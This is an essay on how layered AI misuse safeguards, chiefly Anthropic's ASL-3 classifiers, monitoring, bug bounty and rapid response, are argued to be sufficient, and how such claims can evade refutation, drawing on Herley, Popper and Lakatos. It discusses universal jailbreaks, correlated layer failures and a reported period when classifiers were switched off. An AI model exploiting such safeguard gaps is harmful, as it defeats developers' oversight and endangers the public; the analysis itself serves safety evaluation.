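# How Defence-in-Depth Claims for AI Safeguards Avoid Refutation

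## What a layered-safety claim says and what would refute it

Defence in depth means using several safeguards, so that if one fails another can still prevent the harm. AI developers use this approach to prevent misuse of their models. A capable language model may have learned enough biology to help someone make a weapon, and training it to refuse such requests does not always work. Developers therefore add other safeguards, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and argue that the model is safe to release because a harmful request would have to get past all of them.

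The argument may well be sound in a given case. But one of its premises is that each safeguard will sometimes fail, so finding a failure does not obviously count against it, and we have to ask what would.

### Where the idea comes from

"Defence in depth" was originally a military term. A defender who holds several lines can lose the first and still stop the attack. Nuclear engineers adopted the idea in the twentieth century and gave it its standard engineering form. In a typical power reactor, a ceramic pellet holds most of the radioactive material, a metal tube encloses the pellets, a steel vessel and its piping enclose the tubes, and a containment building encloses everything. Emergency cooling systems and, as a last resort, evacuation plans back up these barriers. Engineers can test many of these parts separately, and the usual threats to them, such as corrosion, a broken pipe or a tired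 operator, are not deliberate. Computer security specialists later borrowed the idea for a setting in which adversaries study the barriers to find a way round them.

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, gave the best-known illustration of defence in depth. He compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese standing in a row, with holes representing their weaknesses. Usually a hazard that gets through a hole in one slice hits solid cheese in another, but an accident happens when the holes line up. Several mediocre safeguards can therefore be more useful than one good one. The safety of the whole system depends on how often the holes line up, which the illustration doesn't quantify.

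A layer is a single safeguard, and a stack is all of a system's layers. A miss is a harmful case that one layer fails to stop, and a breach is a harmful case that passes every layer meant to stop it. The joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that all the layers miss.

### Anthropic's six layers

In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It had not determined that the model needed them and applied them as a precaution. Some of the protections guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, against theft. The others concern people who use the model through ordinary channels to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic worries most about the universal jailbreak, a single prompting technique that defeats a model's safeguards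 for most questions in a field. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes six layers against it:

- Real-time classifiers, which are language models trained to recognise a narrow class of harmful content. They check what users send and what the model writes, and they block the answer. At launch they covered biological weapons only.
- Offline monitoring, in which other classifiers review activity after the event. These can be slower and therefore more accurate, but they cannot stop the exchange they flag.
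- A bug bounty, which pays outside researchers who find and report universal jailbreaks.
- Threat intelligence: hired vendors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks on offer.
- Rapid response. Once Anthropic knows of a jailbreak, it can generate many variants of it and train a classifier to block them, within days to weeks.
- Access controls, by which Anthropic vets organisations whose legitimate work needs the blocked material and exempts them from some of the classifiers.

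Underneath lies an older protection, the model's own training to refuse.

Anthropic counts its layers differently in different places. Its table of requirements lists only the first four measures under "defense in depth" and puts rapid response and access controls under other headings, but its running text counts all of these measures together with the older ones. Its October 2024 plan had "four main layers", grouped differently again. In the Swiss cheese model, only refusal training and the real-time classifiers are slices, because only they stand between a request and its answer. Offline monitoring, the bounty and threat intelligence find holes, rapid response closes them, and access controls determine who may bypass the classifiers.

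Detecting and responding to an attack after it has begun can still prevent harm if the attack is slow enough. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) relies on the expectation that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so a monitor that catches such a person in the first week is useful even if it blocked nothing. It is much less useful against someone who needs only one good answer. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker in that case, which it judges less likely.

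Anthropic has kept the layers after replacing the policy that first required them. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, the company commits to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. It lists classifiers at least as robust as the original ones, access controls, bug bounties, threat intelligence and red-teaming (attempts by testers to defeat the safeguards). The list omits offline monitoring and rapid response, though Anthropic reserves the right to change specifics as long as the measures become no weaker. It adds that it can give no guarantees against attackers who keep adapting, and states more bluntly in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This is candid and probably right. It also means that Anthropic now commits to the measures but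 only hopes and expects that they will be enough.

Anthropic published its latest risk report, an assessment of the dangers its models pose, in August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi found that the report's discussion of classifiers mostly repeats earlier reports, and that Anthropic calls the biological risk low but not negligible. The new information was that the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A single flag, meant for internal use, had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

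Anthropic then had a model search the transcripts. Its staff read the 62 high-risk conversations that came from neither its own teams nor deliberate red-teaming, plus a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but it now considers similar gaps more likely.

### The full form of the claim

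A claim is falsifiable if it rules out something that people could in principle observe. Observing it would give them a reason to abandon the claim.

"The model has several layers of protection and is safe to release" rules out very little. Here is a form that rules out more:

*Against attacker A with budget B, over period T, stack S keeps harm H below probability p.*

A is the attacker model, which specifies who is trying to cause the harm and what skill, knowledge and access they have. B is the attack budget, the time, money, accounts and attempts this attacker has. S must list the layers and where they run. The probability p sets the failure threshold, the breach rate at which the developer will abandon the claim.

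Suppose a person with a biology degree and no inside help (A) has 100 hours and ten accounts (B). A developer claims that, at any time in the year after release (T), this person has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance (p) of getting complete answers to a fixed set of eight dangerous questions (H) from a model with its refusal training and classifiers as shipped (S). The developer hires twenty people who fit the description, and in the seventh month one of them succeeds after 60 hours. If the claim were true and the testers worked separately, the chance of at least one success would be at most 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. One success does not conclusively refute a claim about probabilities, but the developer must now either accept that something this unlikely happened or withdraw the claim. It can say before testing how unlikely a result would have to be for it to withdraw.

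Now remove the terms one at a time and keep the successful tester.

Without A, the developer can reply that the tester was unusually gifted and that no real terrorist would be. Without B, it can reply that nobody outside a paid test would put in 60 hours. Without T, it can reply that it has since fixed the flaw and that the claim is about the current system, and it can say the same after the next breach. Attackers' means also change over time. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human bounty submissions in 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounty, so a claim about what an attacker can do in 100 hours needs a date.

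Without S, the developer can point to another layer that the tester never met, or say that a layer happened to be off and the stack itself did not fail. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk when it wrote its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic could have made a similar reply, that the platforms lay outside the stack, but it revised the February rating from "very low" to "low" instead.

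If a layered-safety claim doesn't specify which answers count as harmful (H), a defender can always say that the answers a tester obtained weren't the truly dangerous ones. If it doesn't specify how often attacks may succeed (p), the defender can dismiss one success in twenty as the residual risk that everybody had admitted.

Anthropic's 2025 claim fills in part of the form. The attacker is an individual or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The budget is "persistent attempts", which the company explains as dozens of queries over weeks or months. The harm is the catastrophic use of such weapons, counting only what AI adds to the tools attackers had in 2023. When Anthropic announced the protections, it also said they do not aim to stop jailbreaks that are not universal, the release of single facts that are commonly available, or harms unrelated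 to these weapons. An exclusion makes a claim narrower and easier to test if it is stated before any breach, but it is an excuse if it is first mentioned afterwards.

For p there is no number. In the deployment report Anthropic explains that real-world statistics on this kind of harm do not exist and that it cannot make confident quantitative statements about it. It reads its own standard qualitatively, as a duty to find the likeliest paths to harm and put "significant obstacles" in them. It also withholds details of the threats it has in mind, so as not to encourage attempts. Both reasons are respectable. An outsider who hears of a breach nevertheless cannot tell from the published claim whether the breach is one too many, and a good reason for leaving a term out does not restore the test that went with it. (A developer could put a number on something nearer to hand than catastrophe, as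 the invented example does with its eight questions.)

### Multiplying the layers

Much of the appeal of a stack comes from a piece of arithmetic. If the layers fail independently, the joint miss rate is the product of the separate miss rates:

m = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Three layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases would together miss 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if they failed independently. A reader who sees a list of six layers may do this multiplication unprompted.

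Independence here means that a case which has passed one layer is no more likely than any other to pass the next. This is an assumption, and installing three layers does not make it true. If the same cases defeat all three, the joint miss rate is 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% expected under independence. Only testing the layers together can show the actual rate for a given stack. There is reason to doubt independence even before testing, because attackers look for requests that get through every layer instead of sending a random sample of harmful ones. Layers can also fail together without an attacker. On the contractor platforms, one flag disabled both the classifiers and the logs that any later review would have needed.

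The rule also applies only to layers that each get a chance to stop the same case, so multiplying a classifier's miss rate by a bug bounty's makes no sense.

### Sufficient, necessary, or merely helpful

People who argue about safeguards often conflate three claims. The first is that the stack is sufficient, meaning that it keeps the harm below p. This is the full form of the claim given above, and enough breaches would refute it. The second is that a particular layer is necessary, meaning that the harm would rise above p without it. Refuting this claim would require showing that a stack without the layer is safe. The security researcher Cormac Herley regards such claims as unfalsifiable because no observation establishes that a system is safe. The third is that a layer improves safety. This is the most modest claim and the easiest to test, by comparing how often similar attackers succeed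 with the layer and without it.

Evidence that a safeguard improves security does not show that the security is sufficient. A classifier that cuts successful attacks from 20% to 10% has halved them, but whether 10% is acceptable depends entirely on p. When p is not given, improvement is easily mistaken for sufficiency. Anthropic's red-teaming indicates that its classifiers make universal jailbreaks much harder to find, which is a substantial improvement, since almost anyone could find one when the company wrote its standard. Anthropic concludes from this that it has met the standard. That inference is valid only because the company reads the standard as requiring significant obstacles, so that enough improvement counts as sufficient. Anthropic openly acknowledges that stricter readings exist, and argues that they would impose burdens out of proportion to their benefits.

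The current policy's promise to keep classifiers at least as robust as the first ones is also comparative. Someone could test it by keeping the old classifiers and running the same attacks on both sets. But harm could rise even if the promise is kept, because attackers could get better.

### Five ways to keep the claim safe

An immunising move is a change or omission that shields a claim from contrary evidence without giving it any new way to fail. Five such moves matter for AI safeguards. A developer may leave the attacker undescribed, so that it can dismiss any successful attacker as too skilled or too persistent to count. It may fail to say what level of failure would refute the claim, so any number of breaches is compatible with "low risk". It may count breaches with the monitor whose reliability is in question, so the count leaves out any breaches the monitor misses. It may add a layer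 after every breach and make the same claim about the new stack. Or it may hold that adding a layer can never make a stack less safe (the monotonicity claim), and so see no need to test whether the new layer has done any harm.

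## Why an absence of incidents does not test a layer

Suppose a developer adds a classifier to its safeguards, and a year passes without any known misuse. This does not show that the classifier works, because the year would have looked the same if nobody had tried to misuse the model, or if refusal training had stopped everyone who did. For the same reasons, if the developer then removed the classifier and another year passed without known misuse, that would not show that the classifier was unnecessary.

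Computer security has had this problem for decades. Herley (2016) stated it precisely in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. Most of his examples involve passwords, but the argument applies to any safeguard.

### What an observation can refute

Herley uses x for whatever protects an asset, such as the password on a bank account. He puts every possible x that will avoid bad outcomes in a set Y, and the rest in not-Y. He doesn't define a bad outcome and assumes only that people recognise one when it happens.

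1. The owner wants protection in the future, with no end date. If a thief guesses the password and empties the account, the password was in not-Y. If no thief has done so yet, one may still do so tomorrow. People can therefore observe that something is in not-Y, but never that it is in Y.
2. Let X be the set of things with some feature, such as passwords of at least eight characters. "X is sufficient for security" means that everything in X is also in Y. A single eight-character password that a thief guesses refutes this.
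3. "X is necessary for security" means that everything in Y is also in X. To refute this, someone would have to produce a member of Y that lies outside X, which here means a secure password of seven characters or fewer.
4. Nobody can observe that a password is secure, so nobody can produce one. No observation refutes the claim that X is necessary, whatever X is.

Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. By his own argument, this is not a counterexample to the eight-character rule, because somebody may guess the password next week.

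Others had noticed before Herley that tests can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. *Towards a Science of Trust* (2015), by Dusko Pavlovic, adapts this point from the physicist Richard Feynman's account of scientific theories and concludes that every security claim has a lifetime. Herley applied the point to claims that a security measure is necessary.

He also considers some ways around this problem. We could define security as something we can check, such as resistance to a given number of guesses. Secure passwords are then easy to find, but the definition doesn't measure theft, and people who satisfy it may fare no better than people who don't. We could instead set design goals and verify that a system meets them. An attack that succeeds even though the system meets the goals shows that they were insufficient, but again nothing shows that all of them were necessary.

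We could also deduce that a measure is necessary from assumptions about attackers. Such a proof has to assume that attackers can do something, such as steal the file of stored passwords. If that assumption is wrong, no observation will expose the mistake, since the absence of a theft doesn't prove that theft is impossible. A successful attack will, however, expose a mistaken assumption that attackers cannot do something.

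Herley says that the prediction of a bad event cannot be refuted unless it names a period. A layered-safety claim, stated in full, does name one. For example, "Without the classifier, somebody will extract answers to all eight questions by December" could be refuted by removing the classifier and waiting until January. But a careful developer would claim only that, without the classifier, the chance of harm exceeds p, and a year without harm is weak evidence against that. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 5%, which is surely more than any developer would accept, 19 years in 20 would still pass without one. Naming the period removes the logical obstacle to testing the claim, but there are still far too few data to test it.

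### Improvement, and the lifeboats

In practice, people usually say that a measure helps rather than that it is strictly necessary. To test this, Herley compares the outcomes of people who use the measure with those of people who don't. If the users do better, the claim is supported, and if they do worse, it is false. Herley gives three reasons why defenders can keep the claim even if there is no difference.

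The measure may be a backup. Lifeboats make no difference to a ship's passengers unless the ship sinks. Attackers may also be using another route. If guessing a password is easier than watching someone type it, a defence against watchers may show no effect until guessing becomes harder. Or the attack may be too rare for a comparison to detect the measure's effect. If it hits one user in a million each year, a comparison would need millions of users over several years. With a million users in each group, a measure that halved the risk would reduce the expected number of victims in a year from one to a half.

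All of these are good reasons, and sometimes they are true, but someone defending a measure that does nothing could give them just as easily.

Anthropic's contractor platforms ran for a year without blocking classifiers, and no clearly concerning misuse came to light. This could have happened whether the classifiers were excellent or worthless, so it doesn't show that they are unnecessary. The models' own refusals may have stopped whatever the classifiers would have blocked. Anyone planning an attack had little reason to take a contracting job to carry it out, and such people are so rare that there may have been none among those with access.

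Of the three, the lifeboat reason causes the most difficulty for defence in depth, because a stack consists of layers that back each other up. Suppose attackers make N harmful requests, the main layer misses a share m₁ of them, and the backup catches a share c of those that reach it. Then

breaches prevented by the backup = N × m₁ × c

If a main layer misses 1% of 10,000 harmful requests, 100 reach the backup. A backup that catches half of them stops 50, which is easy to see by counting breaches with and without it. If the main layer misses only one request in 10,000, the backup receives a single request and has an even chance of stopping it. The better the main layer is, the less we can learn about the backup from outcomes. Developers tend to release models when they think their main defences are good, which is when the backups are hardest to assess.

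The problem is worse when we don't know which layers are stopping attacks. A developer might have three classifiers, where either of the first two would stop every attack that occurs this year and the third does nothing. The developer could remove any one of them and no attack would succeed. It can truthfully say that the first two back each other up, and if it falsely said that the third was also a backup, nothing in the incident record would contradict it.

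### The ratchet

If Herley is right, a collection of safeguards can only grow. When a new attack shows that the existing measures were insufficient, people add another. Since nothing can show that a measure was unnecessary, they never have grounds to remove one. Herley compares this to a ratchet, and in the abstract of a 2016 talk he wrote, "Once we go wrong we stay wrong and errors accumulate."

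One problem is waste, which matters more if it recurs. Herley's example of tolerable waste is Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key. If engineers wrongly believed it was the only possible method, they would lose little, since most of the work is in analysing and building it once. Password rules, by contrast, require effort from every user for as long as they are in force. A classifier that reads every message is more like a password rule in this respect.

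A second consequence is that nobody can rank the measures by importance. If the advice not to write passwords down and the advice to change them regularly each rest on an untested assumption, we can only ask which assumption sounds more plausible. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed greatly over the importance of common recommendations. An AI developer deciding whether to spend its next month on the real-time classifier or on offline monitoring has the same problem.

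The measures can even become impossible to follow. Using a different random password for each account is sufficient to stop a theft at one site from affecting the others. If people treat this as necessary, someone with 100 accounts and passwords of ordinary strength must remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

In *Uncertainty in security*, his inaugural lecture at the University of Amsterdam, Dekker (2025) applies the argument to organisations. He says that managers are easily convinced that a new control adds security, but anyone who proposes removing one meets an objection that no evidence can refute. He fears that controls of uncertain value are piling up as a result, and calls this "cyber senescence".

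The ratchet is not quite as strict as Herley makes it sound, and some of the best evidence comes from his own later work. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) repeats that no argument can get a security measure removed, but it also describes experiments that went a long way towards doing so. Since the late 1970s, experts had recommended capitals, digits and special characters in passwords on the assumption that users would then choose something close to random. For three decades hardly anyone checked, partly because sites stored passwords in a scrambled form that made checking difficult. When researchers did check, they found that the rules did not have this effect. Others tested the rule that people must change passwords regularly, and found that many new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones.

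These experiments refuted the prediction that a thief who knew the old password would not be able to guess the new one. That prediction had made it believable that regular changes are necessary for security. A stubborn defender could still maintain that they are necessary, because the experiments did not refute that claim itself. Most safeguards come with some account of how they are supposed to work, and people can often test that account even when they can't test the claim that the safeguard is necessary. In the 2017 IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley complained that it had taken decades to find out that the password advice was wrong.

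### Naming the conditions

Herley's own repair is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference:

Outcome(with X, given the conditions) > Outcome(without X, given the conditions)

If a safeguard is meant to help under certain conditions, and outcomes under those conditions are the same with and without it, then it does not help there, and its defenders can't reply that it might have helped under other conditions. Lifeboats are meant to help when a ship sinks, and the dots that hide a password are presumably meant to help when someone else is looking at the screen.

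People often don't state the conditions under which a security measure is supposed to matter. In the slides for his lecture *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Herley recalled that security expert Bruce Schneier took a side on hiding passwords in June 2009 and conceded a week later that he had probably been wrong. Herley asked why such a simple question was so hard, and later listed it among the obvious cases in which nobody had stated the conditions. Vague conditions don't help either. If a measure is supposed to matter against "a sufficiently motivated attacker", its defenders can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

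A recent theoretical paper on computer security, *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), adopts something close to the repair. It lists the benefits its approach might have and pairs each with an observation that would count against it. For example, the suggestion that a larger budget lets defenders cover more would be undermined if there were no improvement on fresh cases once all costs and deadlines were included. The studies have only been proposed so far, but readers already know which results would count against the approach.

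For a backup classifier, the repaired claim might be that it blocks at least nine in ten of the harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer. That claim can be tested without waiting for a disaster.

### Creating the conditions on purpose

We can't ethically sink a ship full of passengers to see whether the lifeboats work, but we can lower the boats in harbour. AI developers are in a better position still, since they can attack a test copy of the whole system as often as they like. A deliberate test can deal with each of the three reasons for discounting equal outcomes:

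- If the layer is a backup, testers can switch off the main layer, or better, collect the requests that get past it and send those to the backup. (Requests that beat one layer may be unusually good at beating others.)
- If attackers might switch to another route, the developer can let the testers choose their route and reward success by any of them.
- If real attacks are rare, testers can make as many as the developer will pay for.

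Suppose a layer cuts an attacker's chance of success from 20% to 10%. A test with about 200 independent attempts with the layer and 200 without it would detect the difference four times out of five, at the usual level of statistical significance. So it is practical, with some work, to test whether a layer helps under stated conditions. Herley accepts this, and says that the only unfalsifiable claims are claims that a measure is necessary and claims that it improves security without any observable improvement in outcomes.

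Claims about a whole stack take much more testing to support. Suppose all twenty testers in the earlier example had failed. That result would occur 36% of the time even if the true chance of success were one in twenty, fifty times what the developer claimed. To be 95% confident that the chance was below the claimed one in a thousand, the developer would need about 3,000 testers to spend 100 hours each and all fail.

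A sceptic who wanted to show that the classifier was unnecessary would need the same 3,000 failures against a stack without it. This is logically possible once the claim specifies the attacker, the budget, the period and p, but it would take 300,000 hours of work. Herley's asymmetry remains as a difference in the work required, which automated attackers may reduce.

In *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017), Spring, Moore and Pym replied to Herley and van Oorschot that falsification is an outdated standard. They argue that philosophers of science have moved on from Popper and that researchers can learn from any well-structured observation, including case studies and natural experiments. They count some routine work as experimental, because an analyst who writes a rule for detecting intrusions, replays recorded network traffic and checks whether the rule fires is testing a hypothesis under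 controlled conditions. This seems right, and sending known attacks to a backup classifier is the same sort of experiment.

However, the reply does not affect the asymmetry itself. In the 2016 paper, Herley explicitly declined to take a side on whether falsifiability separates science from non-science. He complained that people who can't discover their mistakes will keep making them, and one can accept that without following Popper.

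Deliberate tests can also mislead. Spring and colleagues describe a meter that tells users how strong their passwords are. In the laboratory, people with the meter chose better passwords, but it had no discernible effect in a longer field study, in which people chose passwords for something they cared less about. Tests of AI safeguards could mislead in a similar way if paid testers are more or less persistent than real attackers, or try different things. A test also doesn't measure how often its conditions will arise in real life. To decide which of two backups deserves more money, a developer needs to know how well each works when the main layer fails, and how often the main layer fails in the way each is meant to cover. The developer may have to rely mostly on judgement for how often those failures happen.

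Because security cannot be proved, some researchers try to learn more from failures. In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) recommends finding a flaw that the existing protections missed, fixing both the system and the protections, then looking for the next flaw. This is a sensible way to improve an inadequate stack, but because each round only finds and fixes a flaw, the procedure could continue indefinitely without revealing that one of the layers does nothing. Finding that out requires repeating the attacks with that layer switched off.

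## How to tell a repair of a claim from an evasion

People who make a claim can usually keep it after a bad result, even from a well-designed test, by changing something else, such as an assumption about how the test went. Often they are right to do so. A cook whose thermometer shows boiling water at 40 degrees should check the thermometer. Philosophers of science have argued for about a century over which of these changes are reasonable, and much of what they worked out also applies to safeguards.

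### Why some change is always possible

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that physicists never test a hypothesis on its own. To get a prediction from it, they also have to assume things about their instruments, the starting conditions and the absence of interference. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to all our beliefs about the world, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis. If T is the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ are the other assumptions and O is the predicted observation, then

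(T and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) implies O

If O does not occur, at least one item in the brackets is false, but logic alone cannot settle which.

In the earlier example, one of twenty paid testers got dangerous answers from a model, although the developer had put the chance below one in a thousand. To count this against the claim, we have to assume that the tester had no inside help, that the classifiers were running, and that the answers were marked correctly. If a friend at the company had told the tester how the classifiers work, the result would not count against the claim, because the claim was about people without inside help.

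A defender can always find another assumption to blame for a failed prediction. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), imagines a physicist who finds a small planet straying from the path that Newton's theory predicts. The physicist suggests that an unknown planet is pulling it. Astronomers spend three years building a telescope big enough to see the unknown planet, and find nothing. He suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding it, but a satellite finds no cloud. He then suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, and the explanations continue until the original problem is forgotten. Newtonians would have treated the discovery of the planet, the cloud or the field as a triumph for the theory, but they don't count the failure to find them as evidence against it.

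All the physicist's suggestions were reasonable, and astronomers could test them. So we have to ask both whether people can test a change and what happens to the original claim when the change fails the test.

### Popper's rule

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, Karl Popper gives a chapter called *Falsifiability* to this problem. He lists four ways to protect a theory from a bad result. Its supporters can add an assumption, change a definition, doubt the experimenter, or doubt the theorist who derived the prediction. Popper concedes that they can always do one of these things, and that nobody can tell from a theory's logical form alone whether it is open to refutation. That depends on how its supporters treat it when it gets into trouble. His answer is a set of rules that scientists decide to follow:

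- They accept an added assumption only if it makes the theory easier to refute than it was before.
- They may change a definition, but must then examine the theory again as if it were new. They may not quietly change what a word means.
- If others can repeat an experiment, they either accept its result or answer it with another experiment.
- They ignore promises that somebody will one day derive the right prediction.

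Popper's example of a good addition is Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, under which no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. It ruled out arrangements of electrons that physicists would otherwise have had to allow. His example of a bad one is the contraction hypothesis. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found no sign of it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz then proposed that objects shrink in the direction of their motion by just enough to hide the effect. Popper thought this merely restored the agreement between theory and experiment.

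In *Here be Dragons* (2011), the philosopher Maarten Boudry counts the contraction hypothesis among several textbook cases on which opinion is divided. He also points out that an assumption that was untestable when it was new may later become testable. A judgement that a change to a claim creates no new way for the claim to fail is therefore provisional.

Popper makes an exception for harmless assumptions, such as assuming that an observation nobody can repeat was a mistake. He also doesn't think a few stray observations refute a theory, and asks for an effect that others can reproduce. This is sensible in physics, but AI developers should be slower to dismiss a failure they can't reproduce, because even if a model gives a dangerous answer only once, somebody still has it.

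### Judging a series of changes

Lakatos thought it a mistake to judge a theory apart from the series of versions that its supporters produce as they deal with one difficulty after another. He called a series theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some fact that the previous one gave no reason to expect, and empirically progressive if some of these predictions also come true. A series that fails either test is degenerating, and its supporters accommodate each anomaly without learning anything else from it.

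Neptune is the usual example of a progressive change. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted, and Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently proposed that an unknown planet was disturbing it and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found it close to the position Le Verrier had calculated. The contraction hypothesis, if Popper was right about it, is an example of a change that only absorbs an anomaly.

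Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers proposed another unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. They never found it, but proposing Vulcan was as legitimate a repair as proposing Neptune, because it too gave astronomers something to look for.

Böhme describes another example, from computer security. Researchers proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, keeps information confidential. Four years later, other researchers showed that an attack called Spectre could infer secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes. The developers of seL4 could have truthfully replied that the proof never covered timing. Böhme draws the more demanding conclusion that a confidential system must also keep its secrets from affecting its timing. To restore the guarantee, the seL4 project would have to specify every way timing can depend on a secret, which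 would give the claim many more ways to fail.

Lakatos is too patient for our purposes in one respect. He holds that scientists keep a theory until they have a better one, and notes that they accepted Mercury's path as an anomaly 85 years before they accepted it as a refutation of Newton. Popper allows something similar when no rival makes better predictions, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Physicists lost little by using Newton's theory in the meantime. But a developer that keeps a model on the market while looking for a better account of its safeguards exposes other people to the risk, so it should treat the old claim as unsupported until the new one has passed some tests.

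### Arguments that people make and defences that are built in

Popper and Lakatos took most of their examples from physics, whereas Boudry studied conspiracy theories, parapsychology, psychoanalysis and other beliefs that survive a great deal of contrary evidence. In a chapter based on a paper with Johan Braeckman, he distinguishes two ways these beliefs survive it. An *immunising strategy* is an argument that supporters bring in from outside to protect the belief. An *epistemic defence mechanism* is a part of the belief itself that protects it.

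Suppose a tester gets past the safeguards and the developer replies that no real attacker would be so skilled. This reply is a strategy for protecting the claim. If the original claim covered only "realistic attackers" and did not define them, the same protection was built in from the start, and nobody needs to argue for it. The term "immunising move" covers both the strategy and the built-in protection.

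Boudry admits that the distinction between the two is often unclear, because an excuse can become part of the theory. Parapsychologists who kept failing to reproduce their results eventually came to regard elusiveness as a property of psychic powers. Similarly, a developer's excuse for one breach may appear in next year's policy as a standing exclusion. From then on, the exclusion is a fair limit on the claim, but it does not excuse the breach that prompted it.

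Boudry and Braeckman found five types of defence that recur in very different fields. They were not writing about AI, but each type has at least a rough counterpart in claims about safeguards:

- **Vague or shifting terms.** Jehovah's Witnesses who had expected Christ to return in 1873–74 later said that he had done so invisibly. A developer might call a model "resistant to jailbreaks" at launch and explain after a breach that it meant only universal ones. This is probably the most common type in safeguard claims.
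- **Causes that people infer only from their effects.** When a healing ritual fails, believers conclude that someone performed it wrongly, and the failure is their only evidence. A developer reasons in the same way if it calls a tester exceptionally skilled and has no evidence of the skill except the tester's success.
- **Conspiracy thinking.** Believers treat missing evidence as proof of a cover-up and suspect their critics of being part of it. Developers have little use for this in its full form. But some might take a lack of alerts as proof that their safeguards deter misuse, and a flood of alerts as proof that their monitor works, so that any result would be good news.
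- **Changing the rules of the debate.** Some alternative therapists say that every patient is unique and that clinical trials therefore cannot test their treatments. A developer might say that no laboratory test resembles a real attack, but only about the tests it fails.
- **Hidden escape clauses.** Some parapsychologists blame failed experiments on a negative psychic force that sceptics give off. A developer might say that another layer, which it has to keep secret, would have stopped the attack in real life. Such a layer may exist, and there may be good reasons for secrecy, but outsiders cannot tell it from one that does not.

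Boudry names two signs that a rescue of a claim is empty. Supporters could use it to explain away any failure, and they forget about it when things go well. For example, an astrologer who blames a failed prediction on the position of the stars at the moment of conception never mentions conception when a prediction succeeds. This second sign is easy to look for in claims about safeguards. If a developer dismisses a tester's success because paid testers are unlike real attackers, it should not have cited other paid testers' failures as evidence of safety.

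### Severe tests

A claim can pass many tests and still have little support if the tests were easy. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that the claim would probably have failed it if the claim were false.

If twenty testers all fail to break the safeguards, that is weak evidence that an attacker's chance of success is below one in a thousand. If the chance were one in a hundred, all twenty would still fail 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), so the false claim would probably pass. Now suppose the developer hires sixty testers and claims only that the chance is below one in twenty. If that claim were false, at least one tester would succeed at least 95% of the time. Sixty failures would therefore be good evidence for this more modest claim, though still poor evidence for one in a thousand.

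This complicates Popper's rule. Claiming a failure rate of at most one in a thousand rules out more than claiming at most one in twenty, so the rule seems to count against moving to the weaker claim. But a bold claim gains no support from tests it would pass even if it were false, and a developer that can afford only sixty testers should claim only what sixty testers can support. The change is a repair if the developer openly withdraws the stronger claim.

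### Four questions

None of these philosophers wrote a checklist for safeguards. The four questions below combine their requirements into one.

1. *Did the developer fix the term before the result?* The term is whichever part of the claim the reply depends on, such as the attacker, the budget or the failure threshold. In Lakatos's summary of Popper, intellectual honesty means specifying the conditions under which one would give up one's position. A "no" is not fatal, since Le Verrier proposed his planet only after Uranus had strayed, but it makes the next question more important.
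2. *Does the change create new ways to fail?* We should be able to name something that would count against the changed claim and would not have counted against the old one. Someone should also be able to look for it with a reasonably severe test.
3. *Does the developer record the old claim as refuted?* People who relied on the old claim need to know that it was false. A record also lets outsiders see the whole series of changes, which is what Lakatos's imaginary physicist never had to face.
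4. *Does a decision depend on the outcome?* Physicists can leave an anomaly alone for decades, so the philosophers had less reason to ask this. If a developer would keep selling the model whatever the next test showed, the test protects nobody, however precisely the developer words the claim.

### Two replies to the same breach

In the earlier example, a developer made a claim about biology graduates, and one of twenty testers then succeeded. The developer might reply that this tester was unusually gifted.

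The developer's change to its claim is an evasion on all four questions. The tester fitted the original description of the attacker, and the developer changed that description after seeing the result. It has no measure of talent apart from success, so anyone who succeeds in future will also count as gifted. A successful attack can therefore no longer refute the claim, and the change adds no other way to refute it. The developer says that its claim still stands and releases its next model on schedule.

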